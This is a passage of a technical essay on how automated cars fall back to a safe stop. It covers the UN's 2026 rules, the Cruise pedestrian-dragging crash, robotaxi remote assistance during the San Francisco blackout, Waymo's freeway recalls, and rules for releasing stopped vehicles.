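The expected condition requires, at a minimum, that the car stop outside the active lanes unless the surroundings or a part of the vehicle other than the driving system prevents it. This applies at every level of automation, but the driver has to achieve it up to level 3 and the system from level 4. The requirement does not depend on how well the driving system is built, which removes a perverse effect of SAE's current definition. Under that definition, if a manufacturer leaves out a backup power supply, a worse stop is enough because its car can do less after a power failure.

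Walker Smith objects that the line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw. He asks whether a brake actuator, the part that turns a command into braking force, belongs to the driving system, and whether the answer changes if an ordinary car would have the same part. In a vehicle designed from the start for automation, the two may be too closely integrated to separate. SAE concedes that a driving system may share processors and software with the rest of the car. If the brake actuator belongs to the vehicle, a stop in the lane after it breaks can be all that anyone should expect, but if it belongs to the driving system, the same stop is a failure. Manufacturers would therefore have a reason to classify as many parts as possible as vehicle parts.

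He answers that SAE already relies on this distinction when it calls failure mitigation a function of the vehicle. That is a fair reply to SAE, but it doesn't help an investigator who has to classify a shared processor.

Some failures also have more than one cause. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium describes a car that loses its main power supply in stop-and-go traffic and uses up its reserve before it can reach the side of the road. The traffic is an external cause, but a larger reserve would have been enough. Whether the car met the expected condition depends on how large its reserve ought to have been, and Walker Smith's definitions don't settle that. His blizzard stops every vehicle, but lighter snow might blind the sensors while a human driver could still creep to the shoulder, so that case belongs in the same category as the deer example.

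I'd still keep the distinction, because these are disputes about particular parts and quantities. SAE's wording doesn't allow anyone to raise them.

### What the UN rules require

The first global rules for automated driving systems also leave open where a vehicle should stop. The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). There are two texts because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement. The other text, a Global Technical Regulation, falls under a 1998 agreement to which the United States belongs, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains.

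Reports differ on when the rules take effect. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave about one month after adoption, while an AI-generated summary above the Straits Times report gave January 2027. The January date looks more plausible for the UN Regulation, because in a notice dated 30 July the United Nations (2026) still called it a draft and set out how governments could reject it or decline to apply it before it entered into force.

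The UN texts use the term "mitigated risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, a page on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, reports that negotiators drafting the texts proposed replacing "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one annex table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", and setting a deceleration threshold of 4 m/s² in the same rows. "Mitigated" is more accurate than "minimal" because it means only that the risk is lower than it was.

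The rules establish when a car must reach this condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. Under a proposed addition to the accompanying guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, and may have its hazard lights on. Possible end states include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway and driving to the nearest parking spot. The guidance creates no new obligations, so a manufacturer whose cars always stop in the lane would not break the rules for that reason alone.

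This fits the general approach of the rules. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe) and monitoring after sale than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. A manufacturer has to show that its system poses no unreasonable risk, so the safety case brings back the idea of a safe state. The system must also drive at least as well as a competent human driver. If authorities apply this standard to the fallback, they will come close to Walker Smith's floor, since a competent driver in a working car would normally get off the road before stopping.

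Monitoring after sale is the weaker part. Manufacturers have to report when a system fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needed to. In an April 2026 paper, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE pointed out that the draft required no report when a car reached the condition in an unsafe place or had conflicts with other traffic on the way. The draft also didn't define "unsafe place". Under that draft, the car that hit the deer could stop in a live lane without its maker having to report an unsafe stop. A regulator that adopted the expected condition could ask for a report every time a car fell short of it, but would still get no report about the car with the broken driveshaft, which is in just as much danger.

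## When the fallback itself causes harm

A car can also do serious harm while coming to a stop. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while it pulled over to reach a minimal risk condition.

The taxi belonged to Cruise, which General Motors majority-owned. Cruise (2024) published two reports on the crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote one on the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent wrote the other, which was published partly blacked out, on the technical cause. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University (2024) merges their timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and advises readers to assume that both reports put Cruise in the best possible light. Walker Smith (2024) adds in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Quinn Emanuel also worked for General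 Motors and that its report leaves out General Motors' internal discussions.

### The crash of 2 October 2023

Shortly before 9:30 pm, the empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light turned green, both set off. A woman started to cross on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver then fled.

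Exponent calculated that the Cruise car could have avoided her only by braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact, which is about when she landed in its lane. It braked 0.25 seconds before and hit her at 18.6 mph. Drivers typically take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect, so a person at the wheel would probably have hit her too. Koopman is more critical because the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was walking through its lane. Its software had predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The software was also tracking both her and the Nissan, but it did not account for a possible collision between them.

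Whatever one makes of the first impact, the car's fallback controlled what came next.

| Seconds after impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper hits the woman, and the software records a collision at the side of the car |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
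| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds puts the car into a degraded state |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

Cruise's software chose its response to a collision based partly on what the car had hit and where on the car the impact occurred. It treated anything other than a motor vehicle as a vulnerable person, such as a pedestrian. The car was supposed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision of this kind, but after a side collision it was supposed to drive to the outermost lane and stop there.

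The software estimated where the impact had occurred from the position of the object it had been tracking just before. The woman was so close to the front of the car that its lidars detected only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. The car was already in the outermost lane, but Cruise's map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software searched for a better place to stop. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, which makes this a functional insufficiency in ISO's terms.

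Cruise had programmed the car to drive up to 100 feet or one full block while looking for a safe place to stop. It stopped after 20 feet because its left rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which its self-checks classified as a loss of driving ability. Those checks were built to catch broken parts, and they limited the harm without detecting the person under the car.

Exponent calls this final stop immediate, but Koopman notes that Cruise describes that degraded state as a gradual stop. The timeline fits his reading, because the car never exceeded 7.7 mph during the maneuver and took 3 seconds to stop. It therefore braked at most about a quarter as hard as it had after the impact.

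Remote staff in Arizona connected within 5 seconds of the impact, when the car was already dragging the pedestrian. A Cruise employee who later interviewed them noted that one had seen her on the bonnet and heard the bumps, and that another had seen the car "already pulling over". Quinn Emanuel could not question either of them. The car had paused for only a twentieth of a second before it moved again, so the staff could not have intervened even if they were watching closely. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

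A month later Cruise recalled the software in 950 driving systems. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) stated that a car with the updated software would have stayed where it was. Cruise estimated that, without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over 5 million miles when the crash happened. The chance of at least one such crash in that distance is 39% if they happen once every 10 million miles, and 5% if they happen once every 100 million. One crash doesn't refute the estimate, but it makes the 100 million figure hard to believe.

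### The second movement did the added harm

The car hit the woman, and a wheel ran over her, before it first stopped. An emergency stop would not have prevented those injuries, but it would have avoided the further harm caused by driving on. The software drove on because it had misidentified the collision and was trying to reach a place that Cruise had programmed it to prefer. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars, said that this movement increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it. Koopman has no doubt that it made her injuries much worse.

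It seems strange to program a car to move after it has hit something that might be a person. Koopman suggests that intense criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking streets may have led the designers to do this, though he presents the idea as conjecture. Cruise's recall report gives this some support, since the company wrote that it designed the maneuver to minimise safety risks "and other disruption". Keeping the road clear was therefore one of its aims, but the report doesn't show whether public criticism was the reason.

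*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) appears to misdescribe the Cruise crash in one passage. It describes an automated vehicle that ran over a pedestrian and pinned her under a tyre, and blames the vehicle's "sudden stop" for causing more harm. Elsewhere, the paper correctly describes the Cruise crash as a dragging. The sudden stop was the part of the response that worked. An engineer who believed the mistaken version might make cars more likely to move after a collision, which is the behaviour that led to Cruise's recall.

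Cruise staff wrongly told reporters that the car had stopped completely right after the impact, and they kept saying so after senior managers had learned of the dragging. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, alleging that the company had failed to disclose the car's second movement. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's representatives had tried to show regulators the full video without pointing out that movement, but did not find that they had intended to mislead anyone.

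The mistake was easy to make because the first two clips the car sent, which were 3 and 14 seconds long, didn't show the dragging. Investigators can't detect harm done by a fallback if the recording they review ends with the original accident.

### When the stopped car is the hazard

Tandon and colleagues' claim about cars that stop in the way is better supported. San Francisco's transport agency reported in 2023 that robotaxis had repeatedly made unplanned stops in traffic lanes, holding up cars, buses and trams. In North Beach that year, about ten stopped at the same time in narrow streets and could not clear the road. Driverless cars blocked streets again during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, which the next section covers.

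In Austin in 2026, a driverless car stopped in the road near the scene of a shooting that killed three people and sent 14 to hospital. It obstructed an emergency medical vehicle until first responders steered it out of the way by hand. Two years earlier, several driverless cars in the city had pulled over in severe weather, as their designers intended. Pulling over may well have been safer for those cars than driving on through the storm, but they partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp.

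Tandon and colleagues collected these cases from news reports, hearings and court papers because something had gone wrong. The cases are good evidence that such obstructions happen, but not of how often. It is also hard to tell from outside whether a car stopped as a deliberate fallback or got stuck, so the claim that the fallback caused the Austin obstruction is partly the researchers' inference.

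SAE's definition of the minimal risk condition covers only the risk of a crash, so it leaves out the worst harm a stopped car caused in Austin, which was delaying an ambulance. BSI's wider definition would count that delay.

The more familiar danger is that someone drives into the stopped car. The crash data don't measure this well for fallback stops. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026) sorted crashes in which another vehicle hit an automated one by what the automated vehicle was doing at the time. Its categories include stopped, parked and picking up passengers, but a car waiting at a red light and a car that has just performed a fallback would both count as stopped. We could therefore learn little about the danger of a minimal risk condition from a large share of stopped cars among those hit. We'd also need to know how many minutes automated cars spend stopped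 in each kind of place.

A rough calculation shows how the danger of a stopped car depends on the road. In the studies that Exponent cites, drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. If the driver then brakes at 7 m/s², a car travelling at 25 mph needs about 31 to 42 metres to stop, and one travelling at 70 mph needs about 130 to 165 metres. A car stopped in a city lane under street lights is visible from much further away than 42 metres, unless something hides it. On an unlit motorway, a driver may not recognise in time that the lights ahead belong to a stationary car.

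### Where the argument for stopping fails

The usual argument is that stopping reduces risk because a moving car is dangerous and a stopped one is not. Tandon and colleagues object that this assumes the surroundings can adapt to a stationary vehicle. The argument depends on several premises, and different ones fail in different cases.

| Premise | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| A stationary car can't run into anyone | None of these cases |
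| The car can reach its stopping place without hurting anyone | The Cruise crash |
| Drivers coming up behind will see it in time | A stop in a fast, unlit lane |
| Other traffic can get round it | North Beach, where about ten cars stopped together |
| Nobody urgently needs the space | The Austin shooting |
| Someone will soon move it if necessary | North Beach again |

The premise that still holds is the only one a car can check with its own wheel sensors. The others depend on what is around or underneath the car, how well other people can see it, and how quickly help arrives. A car that has just had a fault or a collision may be especially bad at judging its surroundings.

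The North Beach case also shows why a manufacturer can't assess stops one car at a time. A common cause can stop many cars in a fleet at once, just as it can disable redundant parts together. A single stopped car in a narrow street may leave enough room to pass, but the same car may be an obstacle when nine others have stopped around it.

Driving on would not necessarily have been better. Stopping also has to be compared with the alternatives, and a car with no working sensors may have no safe alternative. But a car that can still move usually has several places where it could stop, and some are better than others.

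### Comparing a stop with a short drive

García, Camacho-Torregrosa and colleagues, in *Developing geometric criteria to ensure Minimal Risk Conditions for highly automated vehicles*, rank stopping places by risk, following BSI. Designated parking areas are the safest, followed by laybys, hard shoulders, soft shoulders, side roads, and bus or cycle lanes. Stopping in a lane and blocking all traffic is the most dangerous. They also want designers to consider the drive to the stopping place as well as the place itself, and to adjust the ranking for weather, traffic and the car's load. A hard shoulder is unsuitable if it is too narrow or a barrier blocks it. They propose building refuge lanes beside motorways and "safe harbors" at interchanges, which would give cars better places to stop than today's roads offer.

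*Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues, 2021) argues that an automated car needs a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions because it can lose its abilities in many ways. Cruise had such a hierarchy, which Exponent reproduces.

| Degraded state | What is wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault | Finishes its shift |
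| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes its trip, with stricter limits if needed, and returns for repair |
| 3 | A fault that threatens its ability to drive | Pulls over at the roadside |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually on the backup system and steers clear of places such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

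This hierarchy sorts responses by how well the car can still drive. The Cruise car was not in a degraded state just before the collision. A separate set of rules for collisions then sent it looking for a better place to stop. The car could still drive normally, but its estimate of where the woman was was wrong.

To compare two fallbacks, we need to know how often the car will use each one, how dangerous it is to get to the stopping place, how dangerous the place is, and how long the car will stay there. If f is the number of stops per million miles, m the risk of the maneuver, d the risk per minute at the stopping place and t the number of minutes until someone clears the car, the harm per million miles is

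f × (m + d × t)

The numbers below are invented rates of serious injuries per 10,000 stops. The motorway car has lost its forward radar shortly before reaching a wide shoulder. The city car has just had a collision and is stopped in its lane.

| Option | Maneuver (m) | Each minute (d) | Minutes (t) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, stop in the lane at once | 1 | 0.5 | 20 | 11 |
| Motorway, limp to the shoulder | 3 | 0.025 | 40 | 4 |
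| City, stay in the lane | 0 | 0.2 | 20 | 4 |
| City, pull over with nobody under the car | 1 | 0.05 | 20 | 2 |

On the motorway, driving an impaired car to the shoulder is three times as dangerous as braking in the lane, counting only the maneuver. The shoulder is still the better choice, even though the recovery truck takes twice as long to get there, because a car stopped in the lane is exposed to fast traffic for 20 minutes. Stopping in the lane would be as safe only if someone could clear the car within 6 minutes. Its total risk, 1 for braking plus 0.5 for each minute stopped, would then be 4, the same as the shoulder's.

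How often a car stops can matter more than where. Suppose one manufacturer's cars stop 10 times per million miles, always on the shoulder, and another's stop twice, always in the lane. If the shoulder stops cause 40 injuries per 10 billion miles and the lane stops cause 22, the second manufacturer's cars do less harm despite stopping in a more dangerous place. This comparison is fair only if the eight extra stops were unnecessary. If the second manufacturer's cars kept driving when they should have stopped, the comparison should also count the injuries that resulted.

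In the city, pulling over appears to cause 2 injuries per 10,000 stops if nobody is under the car, compared with 4 for staying put. If somebody is underneath, we assume that moving will certainly cause a serious injury. Pulling over is therefore safer only if the chance that someone is there is below 1 in 5,000. At a chance of 1 in 100, it would cause about 102 injuries per 10,000 stops. When a car has just hit an unidentified object and lost track of a pedestrian beside it, the chance can't be shown to be anywhere near low enough to justify moving.

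This calculation would not have helped the Cruise car, because the car had wrongly recorded the woman at its side and would have put the chance that she was underneath close to zero. Designers can avoid the problem by fixing in advance a high probability that someone is underneath after any collision with something other than a vehicle, and lowering it only when independent evidence rules out a person. Koopman has a similar rule that needs no calculation. He wants the position of every vulnerable person, including anyone under the car, to be unambiguous before the car moves.

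He also argues that after a collision the car should wait briefly for remote staff to check whether anyone is underneath. In this example, waiting half a minute in the lane adds only 0.1 injuries per 10,000 stops. But if there is a 1 in 100 chance that someone is underneath, and remote staff miss more than about 2 in every 100 people trapped there, the car should still stay where it is until someone arrives. A brief wait would probably have been enough in San Francisco, since the woman's feet and lower legs were visible to the car's left side camera throughout.

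*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem that fallbacks triggered by an event, such as switching to a backup after a sensor fails, rely on the system identifying the event correctly. Other methods plan for several possibilities at once and delay the choice between them. A car approaching a junction can follow a path that lets it either continue or stop, depending on whether an oncoming car turns across it. Staying still after a collision also keeps options open, since the car can pull over a minute later but can't undo the dragging.

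Zheng and colleagues give 95% confidence as an example threshold for treating another driver's behaviour as settled. That may be enough for predicting a lane change, when the planner can correct itself a moment later. If the same threshold were used to decide that nobody is under the car, it would allow a 5% chance of dragging someone, which is 250 times the break-even point in the city example.

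An ambulance stuck behind the car changes the comparison again. If every minute of delay raises the patient's chance of dying by 1 in 100, blocking the road for 20 minutes is far worse than a 1 in 100 chance of dragging someone. But the ambulance crew are close enough to look under the car first. If that takes them 15 seconds, it raises the patient's chance of dying by 1 in 400, a quarter of the risk that moving the car without looking would impose on someone who might be trapped.

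## Remote help and getting out of the stopped state

The people who help a driverless taxi usually work in an office, sometimes on another continent, and see only what the car's cameras send them, whereas an ambulance crew can walk up to a stopped car and look under it. Remote helpers answer questions during a trip as well as after a stop, and a car may be standing in traffic while it waits for an answer.

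### Advice and remote driving

SAE International distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. In remote assistance, a remote person gives the car information or advice when it meets a situation its driving system can't manage, and the system keeps driving. In remote driving, the remote person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time.

When a car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reaches an ambiguous situation, its software sends a request to a staff member. That person looks through the car's outside cameras and may choose a lane or propose a path, according to Tangermann's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*. The driving system can reject the advice. Waymo told US senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that an answer takes seconds on average and that the car usually settles the question by itself, as Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote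 assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports. Only a US team that handles crashes may make a stopped car move. The team can send the car forward a short distance at 3 km/h to clear a traffic lane, and Waymo said the team had never done so outside training.

Tesla goes further and lets its remote staff drive a car directly, at up to 10 mph, when everything else has failed, according to Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*. The speed limit matters because the network adds a delay, which is 250 milliseconds for Waymo's staff in the Philippines, according to etn.se's *Ingen vill berätta hur ofta robotaxi får hjälp*, a Swedish trade report. In that time a car travels about a metre at 10 mph and nearly 8 metres at 70 mph, before the person has begun to react.

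In February, Waymo had about 70 assistance staff on duty at any time, or one for every 43 of its 3,000 cars, and was giving more than 400,000 rides a week (Waymo, 2026). About half of the staff work in the Philippines, according to *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (Axios, 2026). By November the fleet had grown to 4,488 cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo would have needed about 105 people on duty to keep the same ratio.

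Outsiders can't tell whether that is enough, because all seven operators that Senator Markey questioned refused to say how often their staff step in. His office also found that each company sets its own limit on network delay. Every company claimed that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's office said that a National Transportation Safety Board investigation into an incident involving a Waymo casts doubt on this.

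Waymo's remote staff respond to requests from the cars rather than watching them for signs of trouble, so they can help only with problems that the driving system has detected. A car that mistakes a lorry for an overhead sign, for example, doesn't request help.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped before junctions with their hazard lights blinking. Others stopped in the middle, and drivers had to swerve around them.

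Waymo explained what happened in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every driver halts and then takes a turn. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the software occasionally asks a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo had added these checks as a precaution when it first deployed its cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time many requests came at once and formed a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

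When city officials urged residents to stay off the streets, Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. Afterwards it began updating the software with information about regional outages, so that cars could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights "more decisively".

Every car may have been working as designed. Asking for confirmation is sensible for one car at one dark signal, but the power cut gave hundreds of cars the same reason to ask at the same time. The power cut was a common cause, like the failure of a shared power supply that disables two redundant computers, except that the cars shared staff.

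Walker Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* first offered three possible explanations. The outage might have cut the wireless link, the cars might have rejected advice from remote workers, or the company might have managed its queue of requests badly. Waymo's statement suggests the queue was the problem, though it doesn't exclude the other two. A car's ability to reject advice protects it from a remote worker's mistakes, but can also leave it stuck when the worker is right.

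He also objects to the cars waiting in live traffic lanes. A car that pauses in one where a human driver would not, he says, should arguably count as level 3, because it needs a person to get it out of danger. His proposed minimum requirement for the minimal risk condition would require a car that can still drive to leave the traffic lanes by itself.

### How a queue of requests builds up

If r requests arrive per minute and each takes h minutes, r × h staff are busy on average. When r × h is greater than the number of staff available, a queue builds up.

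Waymo's 400,000 rides a week come to about 40 a minute. Suppose, using invented figures, that each ride produces one request and each request takes half a minute. Then 40 × 0.5 = 20 of the 70 staff would be busy and 50 would be free, so the company could double its business without noticeable delays.

Now the traffic lights go out in a city where the company has 600 cars. Each car reaches a dark signal after every five minutes of driving and asks for remote help each time. An answer takes two minutes, because the junction is full of cars and a police officer may be waving some of them through. If a staff member were always free to answer, each car would send a request every 7 minutes. The fleet would then send about 86 requests a minute, which would keep 171 remote staff busy.

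The 50 free staff can answer only 25 requests a minute, so each of the 600 cars gets an answer once every 24 minutes. It spends five of those minutes driving, two getting help and the other 17 waiting. At any moment, about 475 cars are stopped, either waiting for help or getting it.

| Change | Staff needed | Wait for an answer | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 171 | 17 minutes | 475 |
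| 100 free staff instead of 50 | 171 | 5 minutes | 350 |
| Requests at only one dark signal in five | 44 | Little or none | About 45 |

Doubling the available staff still leaves more than half the cars at a standstill, while cutting the number of requests almost removes the queue. Waymo's update also reduces requests, by making the cars more decisive. But this means less human checking of the software's judgment at junctions where a mistake could cause a collision.

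Waymo's account may also be incomplete. If its cars had asked for confirmation at one in five of the 7,000 signals they crossed, they would have sent 1,400 requests, which 50 people could handle in 56 minutes at two minutes each. For a serious backlog, the requests must have arrived in a short burst, taken much longer than two minutes each, or reached too few of the staff. Cars that never got across may also have sent requests, but they aren't included in the 7,000. Waymo gave neither the number of requests nor the waiting times, so outsiders can't tell which of these explains the backlog.

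Walker Smith suspects that companies in this industry are poor at sorting and assigning requests, and that this can cause much longer delays than a staff shortage would. He noticed some robotaxis blocking others. If staff answer requests in order of arrival, they may spend two minutes on a car that is blocked by another car that is 300th in the queue. They would have to help the front car first, which means treating the cars as one system.

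He and Matt Wansley had already called for emergency plans that account for overwhelmed remote staff and lost communications. In late 2024 an advisory committee to the US Department of Transportation had also recommended contingency planning.

Regulators have since concentrated on emergency services. California's new rules, described in California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, require companies to answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds. In the invented blackout, an officer whose call joined the same queue as the cars would wait 17 minutes, so a company needs staff who only answer officials' calls. Officials can also order a company to direct its cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. Cars that can drive can obey, but a car waiting for advice in a junction can't until somebody answers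 it.

In July 2026 NHTSA warned robotaxi companies to stop blocking first responders and gave them until the end of the month to make changes, according to WRKO-AM 680's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026). Later that month, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reported on proposed federal standards with the same aim.

### Who may release a stopped car

Parking the fleet cleared the streets, but the cars eventually have to return to the road. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, compared the rules for leaving a minimal risk condition and found them sparse.

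| Rule | What has to happen before the car moves |
|---|---|
| EU | The driving system's self-checks, a person on board or a remote operator, alone or together, confirm that the cause of the stop has gone |
| ISO 23793-1 | A person always has to interact with the system |
| Germany | A remote operator checks the maneuvers that the car proposes and accepts one, or suggests another if the car requests it |
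| Switzerland | A remote operator checks and accepts the car's proposals, but only a driver at the scene may move a car whose system can't move itself |

The EU rule lets a car release itself after a self-check, while the ISO rule always requires a person to release it. In the invented city, all 600 parked cars could leave by themselves under the EU rule when the power came back. Under the ISO rule, 50 people taking two minutes per car would need 24 minutes to release them all. That delay does little harm if the cars are parked out of the way.

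A self-check is good at confirming that a sensor works again but much worse at noticing that the car has misunderstood its surroundings, because the software that made the mistake also does the checking. The Cruise car would have passed a hardware check just before it dragged the woman. A remote operator can bring fresh judgment, but Kröger and Brettin point out that the operator's main source of information is the stopped car's own sensors. If those sensors don't show the person under the car, the operator won't see her.

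The EU rule covers neither causes that can't be removed, such as a broken steering motor, nor partial faults. A car that has lost its backup power supply, for example, can still drive, but the next electrical fault could leave it without power. The EU leaves the procedures for taking over after a stop to the manufacturer's operating manual.

### What the remote operator has to get right

Kröger and Brettin collected nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk maneuver and sorted them into failures, limits of the operational design domain, and events the designers never considered. They drew scenario trees for five of the reasons in two brainstorming sessions with up to eight participants. Each tree starts from a cause, such as a power supply failure in the car, and branches at yes-or-no questions until it reaches an end state. The trees map the operator's decisions but include no probabilities,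 so they don't show how often each decision goes wrong.

In most of the cases examined, the car could reach a minimal risk condition safely. In some, it would have broken traffic rules or kept driving outside its design. Many branches ended with a temporary return to the road, sometimes with a partly defective driving system, and the operator would have to take responsibility for that.

Suppose a car stops on a motorway's hard shoulder in heavy rain, and the rain ends. The operator has to judge whether the rain will return within a few minutes, whether the occupants are all right, and whether the car can rejoin the traffic. If the car pulls straight into the lane and accelerates at 2.5 m/s², it takes 12.5 seconds to reach 70 mph. Vehicles already travelling at 70 mph gain almost 200 metres on it in that time, so the operator needs to see at least that far back through the car's cameras. Kröger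 and Brettin accept that an operator may reasonably leave a working car on the shoulder because rejoining fast traffic is more dangerous than staying there.

The operator's choice is harder when a car has stopped in a motorway lane, because leaving it there is dangerous too. If the operator moves it to the shoulder, the connection may drop halfway, a damaged car may swerve into a faster lane, and drivers who have been going around it don't expect it to move. The operator may also be slow to understand the situation after a long quiet spell, or may be dealing with several cars at once. Kröger and Brettin consider errors rather likely, though they expect fewer as operators gain experience.

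Some stopped vehicles need people at the scene to get them moving again. In April 2024 a Waymo heading back to its depot in San Francisco pulled over among the cones at a closed freeway ramp, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024). Five more Waymos became stuck there. The first car had no permitted way out because its only other route was the freeway, where Waymo then operated only with a human driver. Roadside staff took up to 30 minutes to clear all six cars.

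Kröger and Brettin conclude that if a stop on a road would leave the operator with no acceptable option, the manufacturer should probably take that road out of the operational design domain, even when the car can drive on it well.

### Taking a whole fleet off the freeway

A company can also narrow the operating domain after something goes wrong. Waymo did this twice on freeways in 2026. The cars kept carrying passengers on other roads, so this was a degraded mode for the whole fleet.

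In April and May, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, and seven in the San Francisco area entered lanes closed for roadworks, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo restricted freeway driving and recalled 3,871 cars. In its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the errors to software that might fail to recognise the construction zone or might give too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. A copy of the recall record, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), shows that Waymo began installing an update on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June.

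The update didn't solve the problem. Waymo reported eight more entries into closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, according to Rivers. None caused a collision or an injury. On 6 November a Waymo tried to pass police on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, as Potter (2026) describes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The officers were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars weave across all lanes to hold traffic back. One officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

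On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. The department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said the November incidents had come despite an earlier restriction and the corrections made after May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets. On 19 November it filed a recall covering all 4,488 cars. It had no software fix yet, so the interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

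Remote assistance couldn't prevent these entries, because a car that doesn't recognise a closed lane won't request help with it. The company and the regulator had to detect the failures, and they could respond only after cars had driven into roadworks.

Waymo filed a second recall the same day over how its cars respond to people directing traffic by hand. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Police had also directed traffic by hand during the blackout, so a car that crosses a dark junction more decisively must also respond correctly to their signals.

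The department will reconsider the ban when Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, but a few weeks without an incident would prove little. The whole fleet entered closed lanes eight times in 37 days, or about once every five days. If the test cars drove a tenth as many freeway miles, they would enter one about every 46 days, so they would have a roughly even chance of a month without an entry even if nobody had fixed anything. That chance is higher still because several cars can meet the same closure, so entries come in groups. Five happened on 19 April alone, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. The department would learn more from tests that deliberately send cars past real closures.

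## Degraded modes in aircraft, and when to switch to them

Waymo could keep its cars off freeways while it looked for a fix, but the crew of an airliner that loses part of its flight controls must first land it with whatever control they have left.

Some aircraft have something close to a stopped state. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that an aircraft that takes off vertically can come to rest in a safe place, while a fixed-wing aircraft can fly a safe circle. An aircraft that is safe on one lap will normally be safe on the next, but it can keep circling only while its fuel lasts.

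### How an Airbus steps down

On an airliner with fly-by-wire controls, computers turn the pilot's sidestick movements into electrical signals that move the control surfaces. The flight control law is the relationship between the stick and the aircraft's response (Albright, 2015, *Airbus Control Laws*). Protections built into control laws keep the aircraft within its flight envelope, the range of speeds, attitudes and loads it can safely sustain (Airbus, 2023, *Safety innovation 7 flight envelope protection*). One protection limits the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, because the wing stalls and loses much of its lift if this angle gets too large. In normal law, the computers keep the wing from stalling even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back.

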